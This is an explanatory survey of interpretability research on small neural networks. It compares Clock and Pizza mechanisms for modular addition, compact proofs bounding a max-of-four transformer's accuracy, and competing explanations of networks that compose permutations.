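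He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed that a network's accuracy can depend on whether its neurons treat opposite inputs alike. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using a design that sums the two inputs before any other step, and then replaced the neurons' response function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³, which give opposite results for opposite inputs.

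For a circle of frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the two algorithms give an answer c these logits:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which equals 1 when a and b are equal and shrinks as they move apart on the circle. Clock has no such factor because adding two angles always gives a point on the rim.

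### The dead spot in the middle

On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but the factor is zero for both, so every answer scores zero and a single Pizza circle does not distinguish the two sums.

With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor is never zero. Pizza's logits on one circle are therefore Clock's logits multiplied by a positive number that depends only on a and b. The two formulas rank all 59 answers identically for every pair, so they can't be distinguished by a test that records only the replies.

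But the margins differ greatly. For the most nearly opposite pairs modulo 59, the factor is about 0.027. The correct answer's margin over the next-highest answer is then only 0.00015, compared with 0.0057 under Clock. A slight imperfection in the trained weights can reverse a margin this small.

Circles of other frequencies can compensate for this weakness, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The Pizza network's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, such as 30 and 4, the factors on these circles are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. The first circle contributes almost nothing, but the other two still contribute to the right answer.

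Zhong and colleagues also found that each main circle had a companion with double its frequency. On the dial, doubling moves both 1 and 7 to 2, and both 2 and 8 to 4. The right answers, 8 and 10, are opposite these points. A circle that favours the answer opposite its midpoint therefore works best for the pairs on which the main circle fails. By the end of training, deleting the companions lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

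He and colleagues calculated what happens when a network uses every frequency equally. They studied neurons that square their input, for which the factor is cos² instead of |cos|. The product then splits into three waves:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

Adding up all the frequencies turns each wave into a spike at a single answer. The spike at a + b has the same height however far apart a and b are, so the dead spot disappears. But 2a and 2b get spikes half as high. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the right answer, 13, leads 6 and 20 by only half as much as it leads the other wrong answers.

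### Telling the networks apart

Since both networks answered every held-out sum correctly, Zhong and colleagues needed other measurements to separate them.

*Gradient symmetry* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In a Pizza network, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either has the same effect. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The score is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, which is 100% if they always point in the same direction.

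*Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by that logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in Pizza, and a value near 1 means that the difference hardly matters.

*Circle isolation* is an ablation that keeps only one or a few circles in the embeddings and discards the rest.

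| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with one circle | 32.8% | – |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

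Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of the Pizza network's main circles and fitted both formulas to all its logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. But the formulas are so similar that even if a network's logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain about 80% of their variance by this measure. A moderately good fit to cosines in a + b − c is therefore poor evidence for Clock. The frequency ablations on the network modulo 113 could not have distinguished the two algorithms either, because removing a Pizza network's key frequencies would also ruin its answers.

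Distance irrelevance can be measured from the logits alone, so a tester who saw the logits as well as the answers could have distinguished these two networks without looking inside them. But the tester would first have to think of checking whether the logits depend on a − b, and Zhong and colleagues had a reason to check only once they suspected that a network without working attention might use another method.

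### Changing the strength of attention

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. A rate of 0 gave fixed attention, a rate of 1 gave ordinary attention, and values in between gave a weighted average of the two.

Most networks with circular embeddings used Pizza below a threshold attention rate and Clock above it, and the switch was fairly abrupt. Some networks may use Clock on certain circles and Pizza on others. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention, and so favours Pizza.

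Architecture influences which algorithm a network learns but does not determine it. After several attempts, the researchers trained a network 1,024 units wide with ordinary attention that met their criteria for Pizza, with a gradient symmetry of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. A network with ordinary attention also showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, but it later faded.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks that learned the table. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, plots of the embeddings showed lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left open how these networks add. A later study suggests that these shapes appeared because each plot combined waves of two different frequencies.

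### One algorithm or two

That study, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

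The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. As in the network modulo 113, each circle gives nearly the top score to the wrong answers that lie next to the right one. Suppose the right answer is 30. These are the highest-scoring answers on the Pizza network's three main circles, with frequency 44 written as its equivalent, 15:

| Frequency | Answers with nearly the highest score |
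|---|---|
| 15 | 26, 30, 34 |
| 17 | 23, 30, 37 |
| 3 | 10, 30, 50 |

Only 30 is on all three lists, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores. McCracken and colleagues call this an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It applies to both Pizza and Clock, however the network computes the scores on each circle.

They back the claim with tests on several architectures, including the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. When they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. With more than ln n random frequencies for a modulus of n, there is roughly an even chance that the right answer leads every rival by at least 16% of its score. This suggests five frequencies for a modulus of 113, which is how many the main network there used, and five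 for 59, where the Pizza network had three main circles. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to about 5,000.

The comparison with the theorem is looser than its name suggests. If networks computed exact remainders, they should use frequencies that match the factors of the modulus more often than others. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern modulo 66 but not modulo 91, where 100,000 training runs used all frequencies about equally often. The networks clearly share with the theorem the strategy of combining a few periodic scores that agree only on the right answer, but this similarity doesn't predict which pairs will fail when a circle is missing.

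Some of the same researchers later made the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same even at the level of neurons. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the values entering each group. In both released networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make. A pure Clock would produce only the rim. They then trained 703 networks of each type and found that neurons in both types usually responded most strongly when a and b were close together. They conclude that the pure Clock does not arise naturally in training. A third type, in which the neurons receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, looked clearly different.

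The disc is good evidence that the network with ordinary attention is not a pure Clock. But it doesn't remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits, rather than in the values entering the neurons. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the two older measurements to their own networks, neither always separated the types. Still, on a standard statistical distance, the gap between the types was 0.77 for gradient symmetry, which they label very strong, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They also report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry an extra wave in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak multiplier. "Nearly the same" therefore fairly describes the neurons' inputs but overstates how similar the networks are as a whole.

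Researchers in 2026 do not all use the terms in the same way. He and colleagues treat the factor in a − b as a weakness of the general Fourier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, lists Clock and Pizza as two algorithms but cites the work that unifies them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still regard Pizza as a separate computation, and they checked that their networks did not use it.

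Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the answer depends on the chosen level of abstraction. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. For each procedure they built 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Their method compares a network's internal representations with those of altered copies that keep the same procedure, and then with those of another network. It distinguished all six procedures, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it gave different sorting procedures an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. The six procedures can therefore be grouped into two algorithms at a coarser level of abstraction.

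Clock and Pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. A claim about which algorithm a network uses needs to state that level, just as a claim that the network is correct needs to state its domain. Even then, the evidence may fit more than one description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several incompatible algorithms can pass strict causal tests on a single small network.

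### When the difference matters

Someone who needs only the 3,481 answers can use either network, whichever algorithm it learned, provided that it passes a test on every input and nobody changes it afterwards.

The difference between the two algorithms matters when someone alters the network. With only three circles left, the Pizza network got about 300 of the 3,481 sums wrong, while the Clock network got none wrong. An engineer who wanted to compress a Pizza network, or store its weights with less precision, should first check the pairs whose two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on its main circles. These pairs are likely to have the smallest margins, and a random sample might contain few of them.

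Knowing a network's algorithm is still not enough to predict how well it will withstand damage. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 that all used the same Fourier method but spread it over different numbers of neurons. Under ordinary training, some neurons received a weak learning signal and ended up almost unused. When every neuron received an equally strong signal, the network used nearly all of them.

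Networks with 2,048 neurons per layer reached 99.8% test accuracy with both kinds of training. Sager and colleagues then removed as many neurons from one layer as they could while keeping accuracy at 95%. The ordinary networks needed 33 to 98 neurons in that layer, and the evenly trained ones needed 138 to 229.

In smaller networks with 256 neurons per layer, the even spread protected better against damage. The researchers repeatedly removed whichever neuron's loss would lower accuracy most. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the ordinary networks and after 61 in the evenly trained ones, even though those started with slightly lower accuracy. The ordinary networks were easier to retrain, however. They learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the evenly trained networks and 1,410 for networks starting from scratch, largely because they had unused neurons available.

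## The largest of four numbers: proving accuracy without trying every input

The mechanism found in the modular addition network explains its answers but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a mechanism to derive accuracy guarantees for one-layer transformers that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all, so they could compare each guaranteed accuracy with the actual accuracy.

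Each of 151 networks started from different random weights and trained with weight decay on 384,000 random inputs (2.3% of all possible inputs), using each input once. Each network has only 8,320 weights. At 32 bits per weight, that is less than one bit of storage per training input, so the networks could not have stored the answers one by one.

### Errors that a small test would miss

Accuracy over the whole table averages 0.9992, or about 13,400 wrong answers per network. A network with that accuracy would answer 100 random inputs without a mistake 92% of the time, and 1,000 inputs 45% of the time. A 95% chance of catching at least one error requires about 3,700 random inputs. The standard deviation between networks is 0.0015, almost twice the average error rate, so a few networks must make far more errors than the rest.

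### Attend to the larger number, then copy it

Attention gives each of the four numbers a share, and the shares add up to 1. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number that is 1 smaller, whatever the order of the input. For 12, 40, 41 and 25, the network gives more than three quarters of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. It then copies what it attends to. Full attention to a number raises that number's logit about 22 above a typical wrong answer's.

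This description suggests where errors are likely. If the input is one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets only 53% of the attention and the 40s share the rest. On these averages, the right answer's logit leads by about 1.5. A direct path around the attention step also adds amounts of around 2.5 to the logits, which could be enough to reverse that lead. Only 252 inputs have three numbers exactly one below the maximum, so a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 1.5% chance of including any.

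The networks also copy numbers up to about 6 unreliably. This matters little when the input contains a larger number, but in 2,401 inputs all four numbers are 6 or less. A training set of 384,000 would include only about 55 of these inputs, which may be why the networks copy such small numbers badly.

### Turning the mechanism into a guarantee

A guarantee of this kind consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a proof that, whatever the weights are, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy.

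The simplest such program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. Stopping halfway still gives a valid guarantee, but of at most 50% accuracy, because the untested answers could all be wrong. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross called this the baseline for a proof with no understanding in it. A compact proof is useful if it guarantees more than a partial run of the same length.

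Gross and colleagues group the inputs to shorten the check. For example, they compare 12, 30, 41, 25 with simpler inputs that have the same maximum, the same last number, and copies of a single other number, such as 12, 12, 41, 25 and 30, 30, 41, 25. They treat the last number separately because the network produces its answer at that position. They prove that if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original.

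The proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, which cannot be worse than the worst value in it. The full argument is harder because replacing a number also changes the weights. A proof that allowed every possible set of weights would guarantee only 0% accuracy, because a network that ignored the maximum would always fail.

Three numbers and a count of copies describe each simpler input, so the program goes through at most 64³ = 262,144 triples, which is why the proof is called cubic. Suppose that for a maximum of 41 and a last number of 25, the check succeeds for 38 of the 41 smaller numbers. If 41 appears once among the first three places, the other two places can hold any of the 41 smaller numbers, which makes 3 × 41² = 5,043 inputs. The proof covers the 3 × 38² = 4,332 inputs (86%) in which both of those places hold numbers that passed the check. The network may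 be right on many of the other 711, but they all count as wrong in the proof.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every triple by relying more on the mechanism. Because attention favours larger numbers by about the same factor whatever the last number is, the proofs can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst about how the network copies them. They count an input as wrong if its second-largest value is too close to the maximum. If "too close" meant within four, this step alone would count about 23% of all inputs as wrong.

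| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Wrong answers it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 13,400, the actual number |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ (2 million) | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ (2 million) | 12.0 million |

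The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs only 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower.

### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

An ordinary ablation might set the unexplained part of a network to zero. A proof has to hold even for the worst values that part could take, so it assumes those values instead, which Gross and colleagues describe as a "pessimal ablation".

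Taking the worst case of each part separately can combine cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 when the maximum is 5 and 10 when it is 60. A second part contributes 10 when the maximum is 5 and 0 when it is 60, in both cases give or take 1. The total is always at least 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1, because the first minimum occurs when the maximum is 5 and the second when it is 60. The researchers largely avoid this by moving the average effect of the maximum from the second part into the first before they take minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee drops from 0.702 to 0.349, for about the same number of operations.

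Small errors in the weights cause a harder problem. Attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product has one pattern about 600 times stronger than the next. Multiplying out the matrices shows this directly but takes many operations. It takes fewer operations to approximate each matrix by its main pattern and put a limit on what is left over. The leftovers are small and look like noise, but this calculation can't rule out that they reinforce one another.

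The effect grows quickly with each multiplication. Every entry in a product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times the size of one term. In the worst case it is 32 times the size of one term, or about 5.7 times the typical sum. Combining four matrices takes three multiplications, after which the worst case is about 180 times the typical one. For the trained networks, this kind of calculation gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

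Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, and so matched the description better. This suggests that a high guarantee is evidence for the description it relies on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge competing explanations for similar reasons.

However, the 95% guarantee is weak evidence that the network attends to larger numbers and copies them. The cubic proof behind it uses the division of the network into separate paths and a general property of attention, then checks each path by brute force. Only the sub-cubic proofs use the whole description, and they guarantee about 70% accuracy at best.

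### When the table is too large to run

Gross told Filan that running a network on all the inputs takes a minute or a minute and a half. For finding the largest of four numbers, the exhaustive check is the better test of correctness. It gives the exact accuracy, identifies every failure and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It also tests the network as it runs, with rounding, whereas the proofs treat weights as exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues leave this gap to future work. "Compact" refers only to the time needed to check a proof, which excludes the much longer time people spent studying the network to find it.

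The comparison changes with longer inputs. For the largest of 20 numbers, the table has 64²⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁶. An exhaustive check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the cost of training GPT-3. The cubic proof still takes under two minutes:

| Numbers in the input | Estimated or exact accuracy | Cubic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9992 (exact) | 0.953 |
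| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.914 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.884 |

The estimates for longer inputs come from sampling and are much higher than the guarantees. Sampling would also give a higher figure for four numbers. If a network made 8 mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, a tester could say with 95% confidence that its accuracy was at least 99.86%. A guarantee of 88% or even 95% accuracy is of little use to someone who only wants to know how often the network is right on random inputs.

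But the confidence figure applies only to inputs drawn at random from the table. The proof gives a separate guarantee for each group of inputs, so it also bounds the errors when some groups are more common in use than in the test, or when an adversary chooses the inputs. If the proof covers every input in a group, that group contains no errors for an adversary to find, which no feasible amount of random testing could establish on a table of 10³⁶ inputs.

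Gross and colleagues devised their proofs by studying one network, then applied them to all 151 and to 604 more trained on longer inputs or a larger range of numbers. This reuse makes the work of devising the proofs more worthwhile, but all the networks have the same design and do the same kind of task.

### Neurons that measure an area

The networks that find the largest number are easier to analyse because they have no neuron layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the neuron layer in networks with fixed attention that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. The neurons in these networks have to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had run every input and confirmed that the neurons do this, but that did not show how they do it.

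The answer resembles the way a student estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron has a phase φ, an angle that determines which inputs it responds to most. The neuron's response to an input sets the height of one rectangle, and the size of its weights sets the width. As before, w = 2πk/59, and ReLU is the step that replaces negative values with zero. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the sum over the neurons approximates an integral from −π to π:

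∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The left side starts from half the angle of a + b, which is the direction of the midpoint. The right side is the score that favours the correct answer. The trained weights fit this account closely. The phase of a neuron's effect on the logits is almost exactly twice its input phase, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, as an accurate rectangle approximation requires.

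This interpretation gives a guarantee that takes little compute, because a rectangle's error depends on its width and on how steep the curve is. The slope here never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width d whose height is the curve's value at its midpoint has an error of at most d²/2, whatever a, b and c are. One pass through the 512 neurons therefore limits the error for all 3,481 pairs.

For the four frequencies in their main network, Yip and colleagues guarantee that the sum differs from the integral by at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The actual error, measured by running every input, is only 3% to 5%. The guarantee is loose because rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and the researchers have no way to account for this without a lot of computation.

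An error limit below 100% shows that the interpretation captures something real about the neurons. But the limit covers only one step of the computation, and an error of 48% could easily change an answer, so it does not guarantee that even one sum is correct. Here too, an exhaustive check establishes that the network is correct on all 3,481 pairs.

The account also doesn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies.

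### Attempts on language models

Compact proofs are hard to use more widely mainly because people have had to write one by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this, working with a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The method trains a second network, called a crosscoder, to approximate the model's activations in all layers as a combination of a few features. A proof then has to bound how far this approximation can be from the real activations.

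The limit on the error grows with each layer. If a layer can at most triple an error, the new limit is three times the previous one plus any error the layer adds. Four such layers could multiply an initial error by up to 81. The method gives meaningful limits within a single neuron layer but not for the whole model, so automatic proofs of this kind remain possible only in principle.

Other researchers prove guarantees only for a small region around one input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had classed together because both attend to a repeated name. They asked whether each head would keep the same main target if the input embeddings changed slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.0005, they could guarantee this on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for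 the other. Inspecting attention on the original sentences would not reveal such a large difference in robustness.

These regions are tiny, however. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest input made by swapping one word or word fragment for another. A guarantee at that radius therefore covers many slightly altered embeddings but no other sentence, and a correctness claim would have to cover the rest of the inputs too.

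Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build somewhat larger regions that include versions of a sentence with words replaced by synonyms. They calculate an upper limit on how far the simplified networks used to interpret a layer can differ from the layer itself. In GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers. Retraining one of the simplified networks to account for this limit reduced it by about 90%. But they had to analyse each layer separately, because current methods cannot carry the calculation through the full model.

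## Multiplying permutations: when mechanistic explanations disagree

Compact proofs have also helped researchers judge between rival explanations of the same kind of network. The network's task is to compose two permutations, which are ways to rearrange a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs.

Suppose b moves every object one place to the right and the last object to the front, and a swaps the first two objects. The product ab means b first, then a, so it turns ABCDE into EABCD and then into AEBCD. The product ba turns ABCDE into BACDE and then into EBACD. Only 840 of the 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects give the same answer in both orders, so a network that copied its answer from the reversed pair would usually be wrong.

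The networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each permutation has one embedding for the left position and another for the right. Each neuron receives the sum of two numbers, one from each input, and a final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 120 logits. Clock and Pizza explain different networks, but here two teams trained networks of the same design on the same task and explained them differently.

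### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A permutation of five objects corresponds to a five-by-five matrix, with a 1 in row j and column i if the permutation moves the object in place i to place j, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of ab.

Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation, and the main network used two. The *standard* representation is this grid with its constant part removed, which leaves four dimensions. The *sign* representation is a single number, which is 1 if the permutation amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if odd.

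On this account, the network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by how well its matrix matches the product. Under the standard representation, the score is the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. Using angles to add numbers modulo 113 is a special case, because rotations can be written as matrices.

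Chughtai and colleagues offered four lines of evidence, much like those for the addition network:

- Scores from the two representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- The same two representations account for almost everything in the embeddings.
- The neurons divide into 7 for the sign representation, 119 for the standard one and 2 that never activate. The researchers could read the matrix of ab from the neurons almost exactly.
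- The standard matrix of ab accounts for only 11% of the variance in the 119 neurons, but removing it raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. A uniform guess would give 4.79.

### Cancelling numbers

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that each neuron helps test one fact about the product, such as whether it moves the object in place 1 to place 5.

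The test works by cancellation. Permutation b moves the object in place 1 to some place x, and a moves the object in some place y to place 5. The product moves the object from place 1 to place 5 exactly when x = y. Suppose the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from b, depending on x, and the same numbers with opposite signs from a, depending on y. The two inputs then sum to zero exactly when x = y.

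Of the 25 combinations of places, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one. Because the neuron turns negative sums into zero, it detects only half of the mismatches, and a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the rest. When either neuron is active, it raises the logits of answers that do *not* move the object from place 1 to place 5, and enough tests of this kind leave only one answer.

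A subgroup is a set of permutations closed under composition, such as the 24 that leave the object in place 1 where it is. Composing every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that move the object from place 1 to place 5 form a coset of the subgroup above. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups, including the subgroup of even permutations.

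Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. By their criterion, more than 99.2% of the neurons had inputs that depended mainly on the coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. They also altered the networks in ways that should break or preserve the cancellation, and the results matched their predictions.

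### Why the same evidence fitted both

The two accounts are hard to separate because they involve the same facts. The 25 entries of a permutation's matrix record whether it moves the object from place 1 to place 1, from place 1 to place 2, and so on. A network that tests all 25 facts by cancellation also contains the product's matrix, in different coordinates, so finding that matrix doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices.

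The logits are ambiguous in the same way. Under the matrix account, an answer's score is the number of objects it puts in the same place as ab, minus 1. Under the coset account, it is the number of cosets the answer shares with ab. For cosets of the kind described above, the two scores differ only by that constant 1. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and conclude that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well.

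The main disagreement is about how the neurons combine the two inputs. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it means multiplying 1s and −1s. They also point out that the matrix account doesn't explain why a neuron's inputs take only a few distinct values.

### The structure both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Both had missed a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange. With four objects, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. With five, they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which each permutation's matrix rearranges in the same way that the permutation rearranges the objects.

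Each point has a height along a direction shared by all the neurons for that representation. These heights are the numbers that cancel in the coset account, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The network has a neuron, or a group of neurons, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

Adding up all 25 gives a simple score. Let π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, where a⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes a. If c is the right answer, π leaves everything in place. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, the score of c is

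−[max(0, h_π(1) − h₁) + … + max(0, h_π(5) − h₅)],

where h₁ to h₅ are the heights. The sum in brackets is the total distance that points move upwards under π. The right answer moves nothing and scores 0. An answer for which π swaps the points at heights 4 and 2 scores −2, and one for which it swaps the highest and lowest scores −8. If the heights all differ, any rearrangement moves at least one point upwards, so every wrong answer scores below zero.

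The score depends only on π, so the right answer has the same margin for all 14,400 pairs. Neither earlier account included this result. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices. The coset account was consistent with many sets of numbers that cancel in the right places, including some that would give wrong answers, and it did not determine the output weights.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper. Over 50 training runs, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with the same number of dimensions. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest suitable set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Among the remaining representations, networks also more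 often learned those whose smallest set had fewer points.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs to test the explanations on 100 new networks, all trained on the same random 40% of the table. When run on every pair, the networks averaged 100% accuracy, so their answers were not in dispute.

Their own proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. One run of this network gives its margin for all 14,400 pairs. The proof bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. A pair counts as correct only if its idealised margin exceeds that bound. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for the exhaustive check.

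It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that a different 45 did not fit their description. The reported averages imply that the networks fall into three groups:

| Networks | Does the description fit? | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Yes | At least 95% |
| 10 | Yes | Below 95%, averaging somewhere between 54% and 77% |
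| 45 | No | About 0% |

The 55 networks without a 95% guarantee are no less accurate than the others. For ten of them, the explanation seems right but the proof is too loose to give that guarantee. In the other 45, either the neurons do not all use the same direction or some pairs of points have no neuron. These 45 networks still fill in the table, but nobody has fully explained how. The networks without a shared direction tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

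The proof based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They did not build a proof from the matrix account, whose main gap is the step that such a proof would need to shorten. The comparison therefore shows that the new explanation is more complete, but not that the earlier observations were false. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported for individual neurons.

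### Interventions that a false explanation also passes

The coset account had passed its causal tests, so Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole set and zero alone, which leaves no useful cosets. The coset account cannot be true of these networks, but the tests gave much the same results:

| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
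|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change, replacing each neuron's usual output max(0, x) with |x|, also reduced the loss. This is not specific evidence for cosets, although it had looked especially good. The usual output equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in these networks the x/2 parts cancel when the neurons are added up. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss if the answers are already right. The same happens with any algorithm in which the x/2 parts cancel.

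These interventions could have refuted the coset account, since a network that stayed accurate with one sign reversed could not have been relying on cancellation. The coset account passed, but this did little to support it over other accounts based on cancellation.

### Can an explanation pass too easily?

This is an example of a more general problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looks for every explanation that passes the usual tests in networks small enough to search completely. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for "only the first" and "only the second" separately.

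To test whether a network uses the first method, a researcher runs the network on one input and replaces the activations thought to represent "at least one" with those from another input. The output should then change as the method predicts. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several locations. Many parts of the network could also compute XOR on their own, and each had more than one consistent interpretation.

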